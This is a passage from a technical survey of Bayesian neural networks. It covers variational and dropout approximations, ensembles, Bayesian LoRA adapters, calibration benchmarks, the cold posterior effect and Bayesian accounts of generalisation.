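These variational methods usually assume that the weights are independent under $q$. For a Gaussian posterior with curvature matrix $A$, the best independent approximation gives weight $i$ the variance $1/A_{ii}$. For the straight line, these variances give the error bars in the "diagonal only" column, which are too narrow at $x=0$.

A network can fail in the same way between two groups of data. Take three ReLU units that switch on at $x=-1$, 0 and 1:

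$$f(x)=v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)+v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+v_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

If $v_1=t$, $v_2=-2t$ and $v_3=t$, the function is a tent with height $t$ at $x=0$, and it is zero outside the interval from −1 to 1. If the data lie outside this interval, they do not constrain $t$. The posterior can then give $t$ a standard deviation of 1, which makes the error bar 1 at $x=0$ and 0 at the data. This is possible because the three weights change together. If they are independent, the variance is $\mathrm{Var}(v_1)$ at $x=0$ and $4\,\mathrm{Var}(v_1)+\mathrm{Var}(v_2)$ at $x=1$. The error bar at $x=0$ is then at most half the one at $x=1$, the edge of the data, so fitting the data closely forces both to be small.

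Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved general limits of this kind for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They considered networks whose weights are all independent Gaussians, and two inputs on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it. At any point between the inputs that is closer to the origin than both, the variance of the output is no larger than the sum of the variances at the two inputs. This holds for every choice of means and variances, so a better optimiser or prior cannot avoid it. To check that the approximation was at fault, they fitted a network of 50 hidden units to two clusters of points. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave much wider error bars between the clusters than at them, while the variational method's error bars were as narrow between the clusters as at them.

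With two or more hidden layers, the limits disappear in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that independent Gaussian weights can then approximate any continuous mean and variance as closely as one likes, if the network is wide enough. But training still has to find such a setting, and in their experiments with deeper networks, maximising the bound often led to similar overconfidence. Maximising the bound favours a close match to the whole posterior over weights, and a wide error bar in a gap with no data does not improve the fit.

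The standard benchmarks hid the problem because their test points are drawn at random from the whole data set, so few fall in a gap. In their earlier paper, Foong and colleagues sorted the examples by one input at a time and held out the middle third. On two of the data sets, independent-weight networks failed about as badly as networks with no weight uncertainty, while the linearised Laplace approximation avoided such failures.

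### Is dropout Bayesian?

Dropout regularises a network by setting randomly chosen units to zero at each training step. Programs normally turn it off for predictions. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the network several times, and measuring uncertainty by the spread of the outputs. This method, called Monte Carlo dropout, requires no change to training and no extra storage, but every prediction needs several runs.

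The argument for calling dropout Bayesian is that randomly dropping units defines a distribution over weights. Dropping a unit multiplies all its outgoing weights by zero, so each weight equals either its trained value or zero. Gal and Ghahramani interpreted training with dropout and weight decay as variational inference within this family of distributions.

Foong and colleagues accept the interpretation but note that the training objective is not strictly a lower bound on the log evidence. A distribution that allows only two values for a weight has an infinite divergence from a Gaussian prior, which gives those exact values probability zero. They also proved that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no dropout on the inputs, the variance is a convex function of the input. The variance between two points therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those points, so dropout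 also fails to show greater uncertainty in gaps between data. Dropping inputs as well causes a different problem, even in deep networks. There is always some chance that all the inputs are dropped together, in which case the network gives the same output for every input. Its predictions at two inputs therefore cannot be both clearly different and nearly certain.

Another objection is that dropout's error bars need not shrink as the amount of data grows. Suppose a network has one weight, which it drops with probability 0.1 and otherwise divides by 0.9 to keep the average output unchanged. The standard deviation of its output is then one third of the mean, whether the network was trained on three examples or three million. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, a hundred times as many measurements reduce the standard deviation of the weight in the one-weight model from 0.2 to 0.02. A larger network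 can reduce the spread by distributing the computation across many units, but its error bars still depend on the dropout rate, which people usually choose by hand.

### Are ensembles Bayesian?

A deep ensemble, which is simpler still, averages the predictions of perhaps five or ten networks trained from different random starts. Ten networks take ten times as much computation to train and run as one, and ten times as much storage, though they can train in parallel.

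Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued in 2020 that averaging the predictions of an ensemble of networks is a good approximation to Bayesian averaging, which is an integral over weights. Networks from different peaks of the posterior often compute different functions, while samples from around one peak tend to compute similar ones. An ensemble may therefore capture more of the variation that matters to the integral than a Gaussian carefully fitted to a single peak.

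The members of an ensemble are minima of the training objective, not samples from the posterior. The one-weight model has a single minimum, so every member would end at $w=1.12$ and the ensemble would show no uncertainty, although the posterior standard deviation is 0.2. When the posterior has several peaks, how often training reaches each one depends on the starting points and the optimiser, not on how much probability the peak contains.

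Fitting a Gaussian at each minimum corrects both faults. Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, study such a mixture, in which a minimum at $w_k$ with curvature matrix $A_k$ has a weight proportional to

$$e^{-M(w_k)}\,(\det A_k)^{-1/2}.$$

For a single parameter, if two minima are equally deep but one has a hundred times the curvature of the other, the flatter one counts ten times as much. Egéa and colleagues proved that the mixture approaches the true posterior as the data become more informative, with an error that falls as one over the square root of the amount of information. The proof assumes finitely many minima that are far enough apart and have positive curvature in every direction. Large networks have many flat directions, so they don't meet these conditions.

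### Which weights are uncertain in a language model?

A distribution over billions of weights is too expensive for most of these methods, so researchers usually apply them only to the two thin matrices of a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which changes a layer's weight matrix to

$$W=W_0+BA.$$

Here $A$ is an adapter matrix, not the curvature. If $W_0$ is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and the rank is 8, then $W_0$ has 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ have 32,768 each. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares the main Bayesian versions of low-rank adaptation.

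Laplace-LoRA, by Yang and colleagues (2024), trains the adapter in the usual way and then fits a Gaussian to all its entries, using Kronecker-factored curvature. It linearises the model around the trained adapter, which gives the logits a Gaussian distribution, and then averages the class probabilities over sampled logits. In the comparison it needed far more memory than the other methods, and the gap widened as the models grew. It also did badly with very few training examples, and Samplawski and colleagues suspect that a poor estimate of the curvature was the cause.

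BLoB (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation) applies Bayes by Backprop to $A$ alone. Each entry of $A$ gets a mean and a standard deviation, and training learns $B$ as a matrix of ordinary numbers. Because $B$ is fixed once trained, the change to the layer is linear in $A$, so Gaussian entries in $A$ produce a Gaussian change. The random part of the layer's output can vary only along the columns of $B$, which here means 8 directions out of 4,096. ScalaBL, the method of the 2025 paper *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, goes further:

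$$W=W_0+B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A.$$

The vector $s$ has one entry for each unit of rank and is the only random quantity. In the example, a layer needs 8 standard deviations, compared with 32,768 for BLoB.

Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) adds Gaussian noise with one overall scale to the weights of a finished adapter. A binary search finds the largest scale that keeps performance on a reference data set within a chosen tolerance. The user's tolerance, rather than Bayes' rule, therefore sets the width of the distribution.

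More recent methods differ mainly in what they make random:

| Method | Uncertain | Learned but not random |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | $A$ and $B$ | – |
| BLoB | $A$ | $B$ |
| ScalaBL | $s$ | $A$ and $B$ |
| BaLoRA | $A$, with noise that depends on the input | $B$ |
| Bayesian-LoRA | $A$ and $B$ | – |

*BaLoRA* (2026) gives larger entries of $A$ proportionally more noise, and a small extra network adjusts the amount for each input. The average output of an adapted layer is the same as with ordinary LoRA, so a user can merge the adapter into $W_0$ and run the model without extra computation. The merged model gives only one prediction, so error bars still require the noise. C-LoRA also makes the uncertainty depend on the input, using what *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) describes as a lightweight contextual module.

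*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) makes both matrices random and controls each through a smaller random matrix. The smaller matrix's distribution starts as a Gaussian and passes through a normalizing flow, a learned invertible function that can give it a more complicated shape. Most Bayesian adapters fix the rank in advance, but *BaRA* (2026) lets it vary with the input, so the model can use more capacity in some contexts than in others.

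Samplawski and colleagues averaged ten samples for each prediction, and every sample required a run through the whole language model, even though only the adapter changed between samples. Running the samples one after another used no more memory than a single adapter but made predictions much slower. An ensemble of ten adapters was just as slow and also took ten times as much training.

All these methods leave $W_0$ fixed. The error bars therefore show how much an answer varies among adapters that are plausible given the fine-tuning data. They do not include uncertainty about what the model learned in pretraining. If all the plausible adapters leave a wrong answer from pretraining unchanged, the model will give that answer with a narrow error bar.

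## Do Bayesian networks predict better than ordinary ones?

Any method can put an error bar on a prediction, so researchers judge Bayesian networks on examples held out of training. Small Bayesian networks have beaten strong rivals on data with few examples and many inputs. Among deep networks, ensembles of ordinary networks have usually done as well as Bayesian ones or better. In 2020, the posterior that Bayes' rule prescribes seemed to predict worse than a single ordinary network, and researchers still disagree about why.

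### Scoring probabilities

Accuracy counts how often the most probable class is correct and ignores the probabilities themselves. The log loss does depend on them. It is the average of minus the log probability that a network gives to the correct class, so a network that gives the correct class 1% pays 4.6, compared with 0.7 for one that gives it 50%. The expected calibration error sorts the test predictions into groups by their stated confidence, then compares confidence with accuracy in each group:

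$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_s\frac{n_s}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_s-\text{confidence}_s\big|,$$

where $n_s$ of the $n$ predictions fall in group $s$. If 200 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 95% but only 85% of them are right, that group adds 0.02.

Predictions can be useless even when their calibration error is low. With ten equally common classes, a program that always gives each class a probability of 10% has a calibration error of zero but a log loss of 2.30.

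Of the alternatives to Bayesian methods, temperature scaling takes the least computation. It trains one ordinary network and divides its logits by a constant, chosen to give the lowest log loss on a validation set. If there are two classes and their logits differ by 4, the network's confidence is 98%, and dividing the logits by 2 lowers it to 88%. The most probable class stays the same, and each prediction still takes a single run of the network.

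### Small data sets and the 2003 challenge

On the robot-arm problem, Neal averaged the outputs of networks sampled from the posterior and avoided the overfitting of ordinary training, without a validation set. In his thesis, he extended this to several synthetic and real data sets.

A public competition is a harder test, because the entrants don't choose the data. *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, by Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, describes one held by the NIPS machine learning conference. The competition attracted 78 research groups and had five data sets, each with two classes. One had 100 training examples from mass spectrometry, with 10,000 inputs each. Another had 800 training examples from drug discovery, with 100,000 inputs each. The organisers had added fake inputs that resembled the real ones but carried no information about the class.

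The winners, Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang, first used simple statistical tests or principal components to reduce the inputs to a few hundred at most. They then used Bayesian methods with automatic relevance determination, including networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They also used Dirichlet diffusion trees, a Bayesian clustering method. The table shows selected entries from the final round, with errors averaged over the two classes and the five data sets.

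| Entry | Error | Share of inputs used |
|---|---|---|
| Neal and Zhang, Bayesian networks and diffusion trees | 6.48% | 80.3% |
| Neal, Bayesian networks, few inputs | 7.13% | 4.7% |
| Neal, Bayesian networks, many inputs | 7.27% | 60.3% |
| Navot and Bachrach, best of the other groups | 7.78% | 32.3% |

A week earlier, before the organisers released the validation labels, the five entries with the lowest errors were all by Neal or by Neal and Zhang. The release doubled the number of labelled examples in two of the data sets. Neal and Zhang's error then fell from 6.84% to 6.48%, while the error of an entry by Torkkola and Tuv, based on random forests and a kernel method, fell from 9.07% to 8.04%, so the gap between them narrowed from 2.2 to 1.6 percentage points. This fits the idea that averaging over the posterior helps most when labels are scarce, although entrants could also change their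 methods between the rounds.

Uncertain weights may not account for all of the win, because the diffusion trees also learned from the unlabelled test inputs, which few groups used. Nicholas Johnson later compared the winners' Bayesian networks with four other methods on the same data. The Bayesian networks had an average rank of 1.5, and random forests came second with 2.7. Bagging, which trains ordinary networks on random resamples of the data and averages them, had an average rank of 3.6 with the same architecture, so neither the architecture nor simple averaging explains the result. But on most of the data sets several rivals were within one standard error of the winner, and the Bayesian networks took 384 minutes to train on average, compared with two minutes for the random forests.

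Guyon and colleagues noticed that groups using the same type of classifier reported very different results, and suspected that the choice of hyperparameters was important. Neal's method averages over hyperparameters instead of choosing them, which may have helped it as much as averaging over weights did.

### Deep networks on changed data

Weight uncertainty should be most useful when new inputs differ from the training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained image classifiers on clean pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. They also used Criteo, a set of 37 million records for predicting clicks on advertisements, and randomly replaced a growing share of its categories.

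The table gives the median log loss and calibration error (CE) over the changed versions of each data set.

| Method | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-10 CE | ImageNet log loss | ImageNet CE | Criteo log loss | Criteo CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.12 | 0.127 | 2.91 | 0.102 | 0.79 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.87 | 0.049 | 2.84 | 0.072 | 0.83 | 0.113 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.65 | 0.037 | 2.45 | 0.032 | 0.55 | 0.100 |
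| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.77 | 0.034 | 3.05 | 0.043 | 0.58 | 0.085 |
| Variational inference | 0.82 | 0.064 | – | – | 7.48 | 0.254 |
| Variational, last layer only | 1.16 | 0.135 | 3.50 | 0.106 | 0.63 | 0.127 |

The ensemble had the lowest log loss on all three. Temperature scaling worked well on clean test pictures and mild distortions but less well as the distortion grew, and on Criteo it was worse than no scaling. Its constant comes from validation data that resemble the training data, and it doesn't change when an input is unfamiliar. Dropout improved calibration on ImageNet, but its log loss there was higher than a single network's.

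Even the best Criteo result is poor. About a quarter of the records are clicks, so a program that ignored its inputs and always predicted a 25% chance of a click would have a log loss of 0.56. At the median level of change, only the ensemble did slightly better than that.

On these data sets, the ensemble averaged ten predictions, while dropout and variational inference averaged 128, so extra computation at prediction time doesn't explain the ensemble's lead over the other averaging methods. Training the ensemble took ten times as long as training one network, but Ovadia and colleagues found that five members gave most of the benefit. They also found that doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't make it more accurate or better calibrated under moderate or strong distortion.

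Variational inference had the lowest accuracy of any method on ordinary handwritten test digits, but its probabilities were the best by a wide margin on strongly rotated or shifted ones. This ranking did not carry over to the other data sets, so success on digits is weak evidence of success on larger problems. The CIFAR-10 version was also only partly Bayesian, with one variational layer in each residual branch, because training a whole residual network variationally was difficult.

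None of the methods reliably recognised unfamiliar inputs. In one test, classifiers trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria also received sequences from 60 classes not in their training data. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

### The cold posterior effect

Variational inference and dropout are crude approximations, so their failures might be weak evidence about the true posterior. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the posterior more carefully, using a relative of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that works with small batches of data and skips the acceptance test. They tested a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a second network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. In both cases, predictions averaged over the samples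 were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way.

The predictions improved when they made the posterior sharper than Bayes' rule prescribes. They sampled from

$$P_T(w\mid D)\propto\big[P(D\mid w)\,P(w)\big]^{1/T}=e^{-M(w)/T},$$

where $T$ is the temperature of the posterior and $M$ is minus the log of likelihood times prior. (This has nothing to do with temperature scaling, which rescales the outputs of a finished network.) $T=1$ gives the ordinary posterior, and a temperature below 1 gives a cold posterior. At $T=0$ only the MAP estimate is left.

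In the one-weight model $y=wx$, cooling the posterior to $T=0.1$ leaves the mean at 1.12 and cuts the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.063. Counting each of the three measurements ten times and making the prior ten times as precise would give the same result, so a cold posterior overstates the information in the data.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy and log loss both improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1. At $T=0.0001$, the sampled networks still did better than both the ordinary posterior and the single network. For film reviews, the best temperature was between about 0.01 and 0.2.

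Earlier researchers had also cooled their posteriors, sometimes by accident. Wenzel and colleagues traced one paper's temperature of $1/\sqrt N$ to a programming mistake and found unintended cooling in the original code of another. In a third paper, every image was counted five times to allow for data augmentation. Several variational methods had in effect cooled only the likelihood, by reducing the weight of the divergence from the prior, in one case to between 0.001 and 0.00001.

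If the prior and likelihood are right and the sampling is accurate, the standard posterior ($T=1$) should predict best on average. Neal (2004), in *Bayesian Methods for Machine Learning*, had already objected to changing Bayes' rule just because the change helps on one problem, and compared doing so to modifying Schrödinger's equation. On this view, a cold posterior ($T<1$) that predicts better is a sign of a mistake in the model or the computation.

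### Is the sampler or the prior to blame?

Wenzel and colleagues first checked their sampler on artificial data generated by small networks with weights drawn from the prior, so that $T=1$ had to be best. Their sampler and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo agreed closely, and both predicted best at $T=1$. On the real data, cold posteriors predicted better than $T=1$ with every batch size they tried, so noise from small batches could not fully explain the effect. These checks are reassuring, but the comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo used networks of one to three layers with ten hidden units each, far smaller than a residual network.

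They then examined the prior, a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 on every weight. A typical residual network drawn from it gave high probability to the same few classes for every picture, which is an implausible assumption about photographs. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, and the best temperature fell as networks became deeper or wider.

The prior has the most influence when there is little data, so they also trained on small subsets. On CIFAR-10, the log loss of the ordinary posterior rose gently as the data shrank, while that of the MAP estimate rose steeply. On film reviews, the ordinary posterior got worse faster than the MAP estimate. A deep Bayesian network therefore won't necessarily do better than an ordinary one when data are scarce.

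### Data augmentation

During training on CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues had randomly flipped and cropped the pictures. The sampler sees a different variant at each pass but counts each picture once. If a picture has $K$ variants, its contribution to the log likelihood is in effect

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(t\mid x_k,w).$$

Counting each of a picture's $K$ variants as a separate example would remove the factor $1/K$ from the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to using a likelihood temperature of $1/K$. The variants carry more information than one picture but less than $K$ unrelated ones, so a temperature somewhat below 1 might be a reasonable correction.

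Pavel Izmailov and colleagues tested this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on deep networks, using the full training set at every step. This took hundreds of specialised processors, far too much computation for routine use. Without augmentation, the ordinary posterior gave nearly the best performance, and cooling could even hurt. They concluded that the cold posterior effect was largely an artefact of augmentation. On test data like the training data, their Bayesian average also beat both single networks and deep ensembles, but those were trained without the augmentation that ordinary image classifiers normally use.

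Augmentation can't be the only cause, because the film-review network used none and still did better when cooled. The effect also persisted when Nabarro and colleagues built a likelihood that handles augmentation properly. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that the conditions that produce the effect are hard to identify. For example, a prior learned from data seems to weaken the effect in small models and strengthen it in large ones.

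### Curated labels and label noise

Laurence Aitchison blamed the likelihood for a different reason in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020). The people who assemble an image data set tend to leave out ambiguous pictures. Suppose they show each picture to $S$ labellers and keep it only if all agree. The probability that all $S$ choose label $t$ is

$$P(t\mid x,w)^S,$$

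but the data set records the label once, so the usual likelihood omits the power $S$. Restoring it is the same as cooling the likelihood to $T=1/S$.

For example, suppose a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and three people label each picture. All three choose the first class with probability 0.729 and the second with probability 0.001. They disagree, and drop the picture, with probability 0.27. The probabilities in a cold likelihood don't add up to one, and here the shortfall is the probability that the labellers drop the picture. But the theory explains only mild cooling, because a temperature of 0.01 would require a hundred unanimous labellers per picture.

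Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2022 that the usual likelihood misrepresents the noise in the labels. In regression, a modeller can express confidence in the targets by choosing a large noise precision $\beta$. The standard likelihood for classification has no such setting, so the posterior can assume too much noise in correct labels. Labels in CIFAR-10 are almost free of noise, and cooling gives them more weight in the posterior. Augmentation makes the problem worse by softening the likelihood further. When Kapoor and colleagues used a likelihood with an explicit noise level at $T=1$, they matched or exceeded the performance of cold posteriors. This is a better remedy than cooling because it expresses a belief about the labels without changing Bayes' rule.

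### The choice of approximation

Few people have the computing power to sample a deep network's posterior accurately, and the approximations they use instead can themselves produce a cold posterior effect. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared variational inference, the linearised Laplace approximation and particle methods, which train several networks at once and push them apart. The comparison used three image data sets without augmentation, four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001.

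The method of approximation made a large difference, while the family of prior made little, even though some priors had much heavier tails than others. Variational inference with independent weights showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, while the results for the Laplace approximation varied. Particle methods that push the networks' outputs apart were more sensitive to temperature than those that push their weights apart. Using computationally intensive sampling, Fortuin and colleagues found in 2022 that priors better suited to the architecture can improve predictions and change the strength of the effect, a benefit that cruder approximations may hide.

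Cheng and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Odgers and others showing that variational inference with independent weights can overestimate the variance of predictions, and that cooling compensates. The same approximation can also produce narrow error bars in gaps between data. In the earlier straight-line example, it made the error bar too wide in the middle of the data, at $x=5$, and too narrow far from them, at $x=0$. A temperature of 0.51 corrects the error bar at $x=5$ but shrinks the one at $x=0$ further, from 0.58 to 0.41. The first change improves scores on test sets that resemble the training data, but those scores don't reflect the second.

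Cheng and colleagues advise users to choose the approximation carefully and tune the temperature on validation data before spending much effort on simple priors. This is sensible, but it requires a validation set, which MacKay's framework was meant to make unnecessary.

### Corrupted inputs

Izmailov and colleagues found that averaging a Bayesian network's predictions over accurately sampled weights worked surprisingly badly on corrupted pictures, and that deep ensembles did better. The researchers later traced the Bayesian network's weakness to directions in weight space that the training data do not determine.

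The MAP estimate discards the uncertainty in the weights, which can make it safer when test pictures contain noise that the training pictures lacked. Suppose that 100 pixels are black, with value 0, in every training picture. The weights on those pixels never affect the training error, so their posterior is the same as their prior, say a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Training with weight decay, which gives the MAP estimate, sets these weights to zero, so the network is unaffected if noise in a test picture raises all 100 pixels to 0.5. In each network drawn from the posterior, the same noise adds a random amount with standard deviation $\sqrt{100\times0.25}=5$ to the input of every hidden unit, which can easily outweigh the rest of the picture. Photographs seldom have pixels that are always black, but neighbouring pixels are so closely related that some combinations of them hardly vary,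 which has a similar effect.

### Large networks since 2024

Variational training has become more practical since the 2019 comparison. Shen and colleagues reported that the variational method IVON matched or beat Adam when training residual networks and the language model GPT-2 from scratch, and gave better uncertainty estimates. But IVON still assumes independent weights, and it was one of the variational methods that Cheng and colleagues tested.

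Uncertain weights may also help models that generate images. Such a model can reproduce its training pictures, which raises concerns about privacy. Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, count a generated picture $\hat x$ as memorised if

$$\|\hat x-x^{(1)}\|^2\le c\,\|\hat x-x^{(2)}\|^2,$$

where $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$ are the closest and second-closest training pictures and $c$ is a constant below 1. With $c=\tfrac14$, the closest must be at most half as far away as the second. They draw new weights around those of a trained model and generate pictures with each draw. An ordinary Laplace approximation reduced memorisation but damaged the model, because its straight-line steps can leave the region of good weights. Steps that follow the curved surface of the training error reduced memorisation while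 preserving the model's ability to generalise.

For language models, the number of runs per prediction matters most. Ten draws from a Bayesian adapter require ten runs of the model, as does an ensemble of ten adapters, but temperature scaling requires only one. Temperature scaling is the natural first choice when new questions resemble the fine-tuning data and the user only wants reliable confidence figures. A Bayesian adapter has to improve on it by enough to justify ten times the computation for every answer. Laplace-LoRA did badly on the smallest fine-tuning sets, although weight uncertainty should help most when the set is small.

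## Was the Bayesian account of generalisation accepted?

On the Bayesian account, a network predicts well on new data when its prior favours functions like the true one, and averaging over the prior automatically penalises needless complexity. Many researchers now accept some version of this explanation, but far fewer use Bayesian networks. Critics doubt that the usual priors on weights are good enough to give useful error bars.

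### From networks to Gaussian processes

In his 1991 conference paper, MacKay promised objective ways to compare architectures and to choose the size and type of weight decay, as well as error bars on both weights and outputs. All of this would come from the training data, without setting examples aside. Wolpert complained that "objective" was a strong word for a method that needs a prior. In his 2004 tutorial, Neal conceded that validation sometimes has an advantage. If the noise has a complicated and unknown form, a Bayesian model may underestimate it and overfit, and choosing the regularisation by cross-validation can then work better.

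The ideas still reached textbooks. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) cite three that adopted evidence maximisation: MacKay's own (2003), Bishop's (2006), and Rasmussen and Williams's on Gaussian processes (2006).

By then many Bayesians had moved away from networks, partly because of Neal's own result that a network's prior becomes a Gaussian process as the network widens. In the tutorial, he asked why one shouldn't drop the network and use the Gaussian process directly. The user then only has to choose a covariance function, and Neal thought simple ones might do as well as the complicated ones networks imply. This also removes the need to sample weights. He called sampling "largely an art" that on difficult problems gives only a best guess at the posterior.

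Support vector machines were the main competitor to Gaussian processes. They separate two classes by the widest possible margin, using a kernel function that corresponds to the Gaussian process's covariance function. For $n$ training examples, both methods take time proportional to $n^3$ at worst, but a support vector machine often takes much less because only some of the examples affect its predictions. Gaussian processes have the advantages that they give probabilities, handle more than two classes easily and allow hyperparameters to be inferred from the data. They also kept the Bayesian account without the neural network, so only the people who moved to support vector machines gave up both.

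### The dispute over Occam factors

Bayesians also disagreed about what the account implied for the size of a model. MacKay used Occam factors to explain why a simple model can have higher evidence than a flexible one. Neal argued that deliberately limiting a model's complexity is not useful when the problem is plainly complex. He advised that if a simple model outperforms a complex one, the modeller should build a different complex model that captures whatever made the simple one succeed.

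In an example from his tutorial, a network with 100 hidden units learns a curve from ten noisy points. The network could represent complicated functions that fit the points more closely, but the average over its posterior is a simple curve, smoother than some of the functions being averaged. With 100 points, the same network can follow the curve in more detail.

The statistician Andrew Gelman sided with Neal. In comments on MacKay's 2003 textbook, he wrote that he hated the material on Occam factors. MacKay replied that they did not really disagree. He too wanted models as large as the modeller believed in, and he thought it a mistake to favour simple ones for an arbitrary reason. But he argued that applying Bayes' rule to a large model can have a simplifying effect. For example, if a function has infinitely many parameters and one hyperparameter that controls how much it wiggles, the posterior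 for the hyperparameter usually peaks at a smoother setting, even though wigglier ones would fit the data better. This happens whether or not the modeller intends it, and MacKay called it an automatic Occam's razor.

Gelman was happy with that example, but he still objected to calculations that give, say, a 60% probability that a coefficient is exactly zero, since he would rather keep the coefficient and shrink it. He also worried that people would use Occam's razor as an excuse to delete terms instead of thinking harder about complicated models.

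MacKay was right that the positions are compatible, because the Occam factor follows from averaging and is not an extra rule. But his 1992 procedure also used the evidence to choose the number of hidden units, which is close to what Neal advised against.

### Networks that memorise random labels

From about 2012, large networks trained without Bayesian methods came to dominate image recognition. Their training used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small random batch of examples. These networks generalised well, although they often had far more weights than training examples.

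In a paper that circulated from 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then replaced the correct labels with random ones and trained again. The networks memorised the random labels too, although these could not help them classify new pictures. Several standard theories bound the error on new data by measuring how many different labellings a model can fit. These theories give no useful bound for a model that can fit every labelling, so they could not explain why the same networks did well on new pictures when trained with correct labels. Zhang and colleagues argued that nobody had yet found a precise sense in which such enormous models are simple.

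Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reproduced the puzzle without a deep network. They used logistic regression, which has no hidden units, to separate handwritten 0s from 1s. The model had 785 parameters and was trained on 800 images. With weak weight decay, it generalised well when trained on correct labels and memorised random labels perfectly.

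They then compared its evidence with that of a null model that gives each class a probability of one half. The null model's log evidence is $-800\log2$, or about −555. In the Laplace approximation, logistic regression has the higher evidence if

$$M(w_{\rm MP})+\tfrac12\sum_a\log\frac{\lambda_a+\alpha}{\alpha}<555.$$

For random labels, the left-hand side was above 555 at every strength of weight decay, so the evidence always favoured the null model. For correct labels, it fell below 555 once the decay was strong enough, and it was lowest at the same strength that gave the lowest log loss on test images. The evidence, computed from the training images alone, could therefore distinguish learning from memorising. Smith and Le could not compute the evidence for deep networks, so they cited a finding by Krueger and colleagues that the largest curvature rises when a deep network trains on random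 labels, which suggests lower evidence.

Wilson and Izmailov gave the answer in general form. They separate a model's support, meaning all the data sets to which it gives any probability, from its inductive bias, meaning how it divides the probability among them. A good model has wide support, so it can fit even noise, but gives noise very little probability. They trained a Gaussian process with a smooth covariance function on CIFAR-10:

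| Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 10.4% |
| Correct | 72.8% | 54.3% |

With ten classes, 10.4% is about what chance would give. On a two-class version of the task, the Gaussian process's approximate evidence fell as more of the labels were corrupted. The approximate evidence for a 20-layer residual network on the full data set also fell.

So a model can memorise noise and still prefer structure, and neither trait is unique to deep networks. But this leaves much of deep networks' success unexplained. The 54.3% accuracy is far below the 86% that a residual network reached in the experiments of Immer and colleagues, also without data augmentation.

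Wilson and Izmailov also addressed double descent, in which the test error of ordinary networks falls, rises and then falls again as they get wider. If the Bayesian account is right, a good average over the posterior should improve steadily with width. They tested this with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, in one version with a fifth of the labels reshuffled. Averaging over a Gaussian around a single solution reduced the rise in error, and averaging over Gaussians around several solutions removed it. They also cite work showing that carefully tuned weight decay can reduce double descent, so the result does not prove that averaging is necessary.

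Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. He offers a precise measure of simplicity, the number of bits $K$ in the shortest description of the trained network. If errors count as 0 or 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples,

$$\text{error on new data}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{K\log2+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

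For $n=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, a network that compresses to 8,000 bits has an error on new data at most 24 percentage points above its training error. Memorising 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. The last term is then 1.07, which is more than the largest possible error rate of 1, so the formula gives no useful limit. The best bounds of this family are fairly tight. Wilson cites one that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6%.

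The formula holds for a single network, however it was trained. It uses a prior that favours short descriptions but does not average over a posterior. It therefore supports the Bayesian explanation of why networks generalise, but is not a reason to use a Bayesian network.

### The case against vague priors

The same experiments with random labels led two sceptics to the opposite conclusion. In a blog post, Gelada and Buckman asked what happens if a network trains on a correctly labelled data set $D$ together with extra examples that have wrong labels. It can fit them all, so some setting of the weights gives a function $f_{\rm bad}$ that is right on $D$ and wrong elsewhere. Compare it with a function $f_{\rm good}$ that is right everywhere. Both fit $D$ perfectly, so

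$$\frac{P(f_{\rm good}\mid D)}{P(f_{\rm bad}\mid D)}=\frac{P(f_{\rm good})}{P(f_{\rm bad})}.$$

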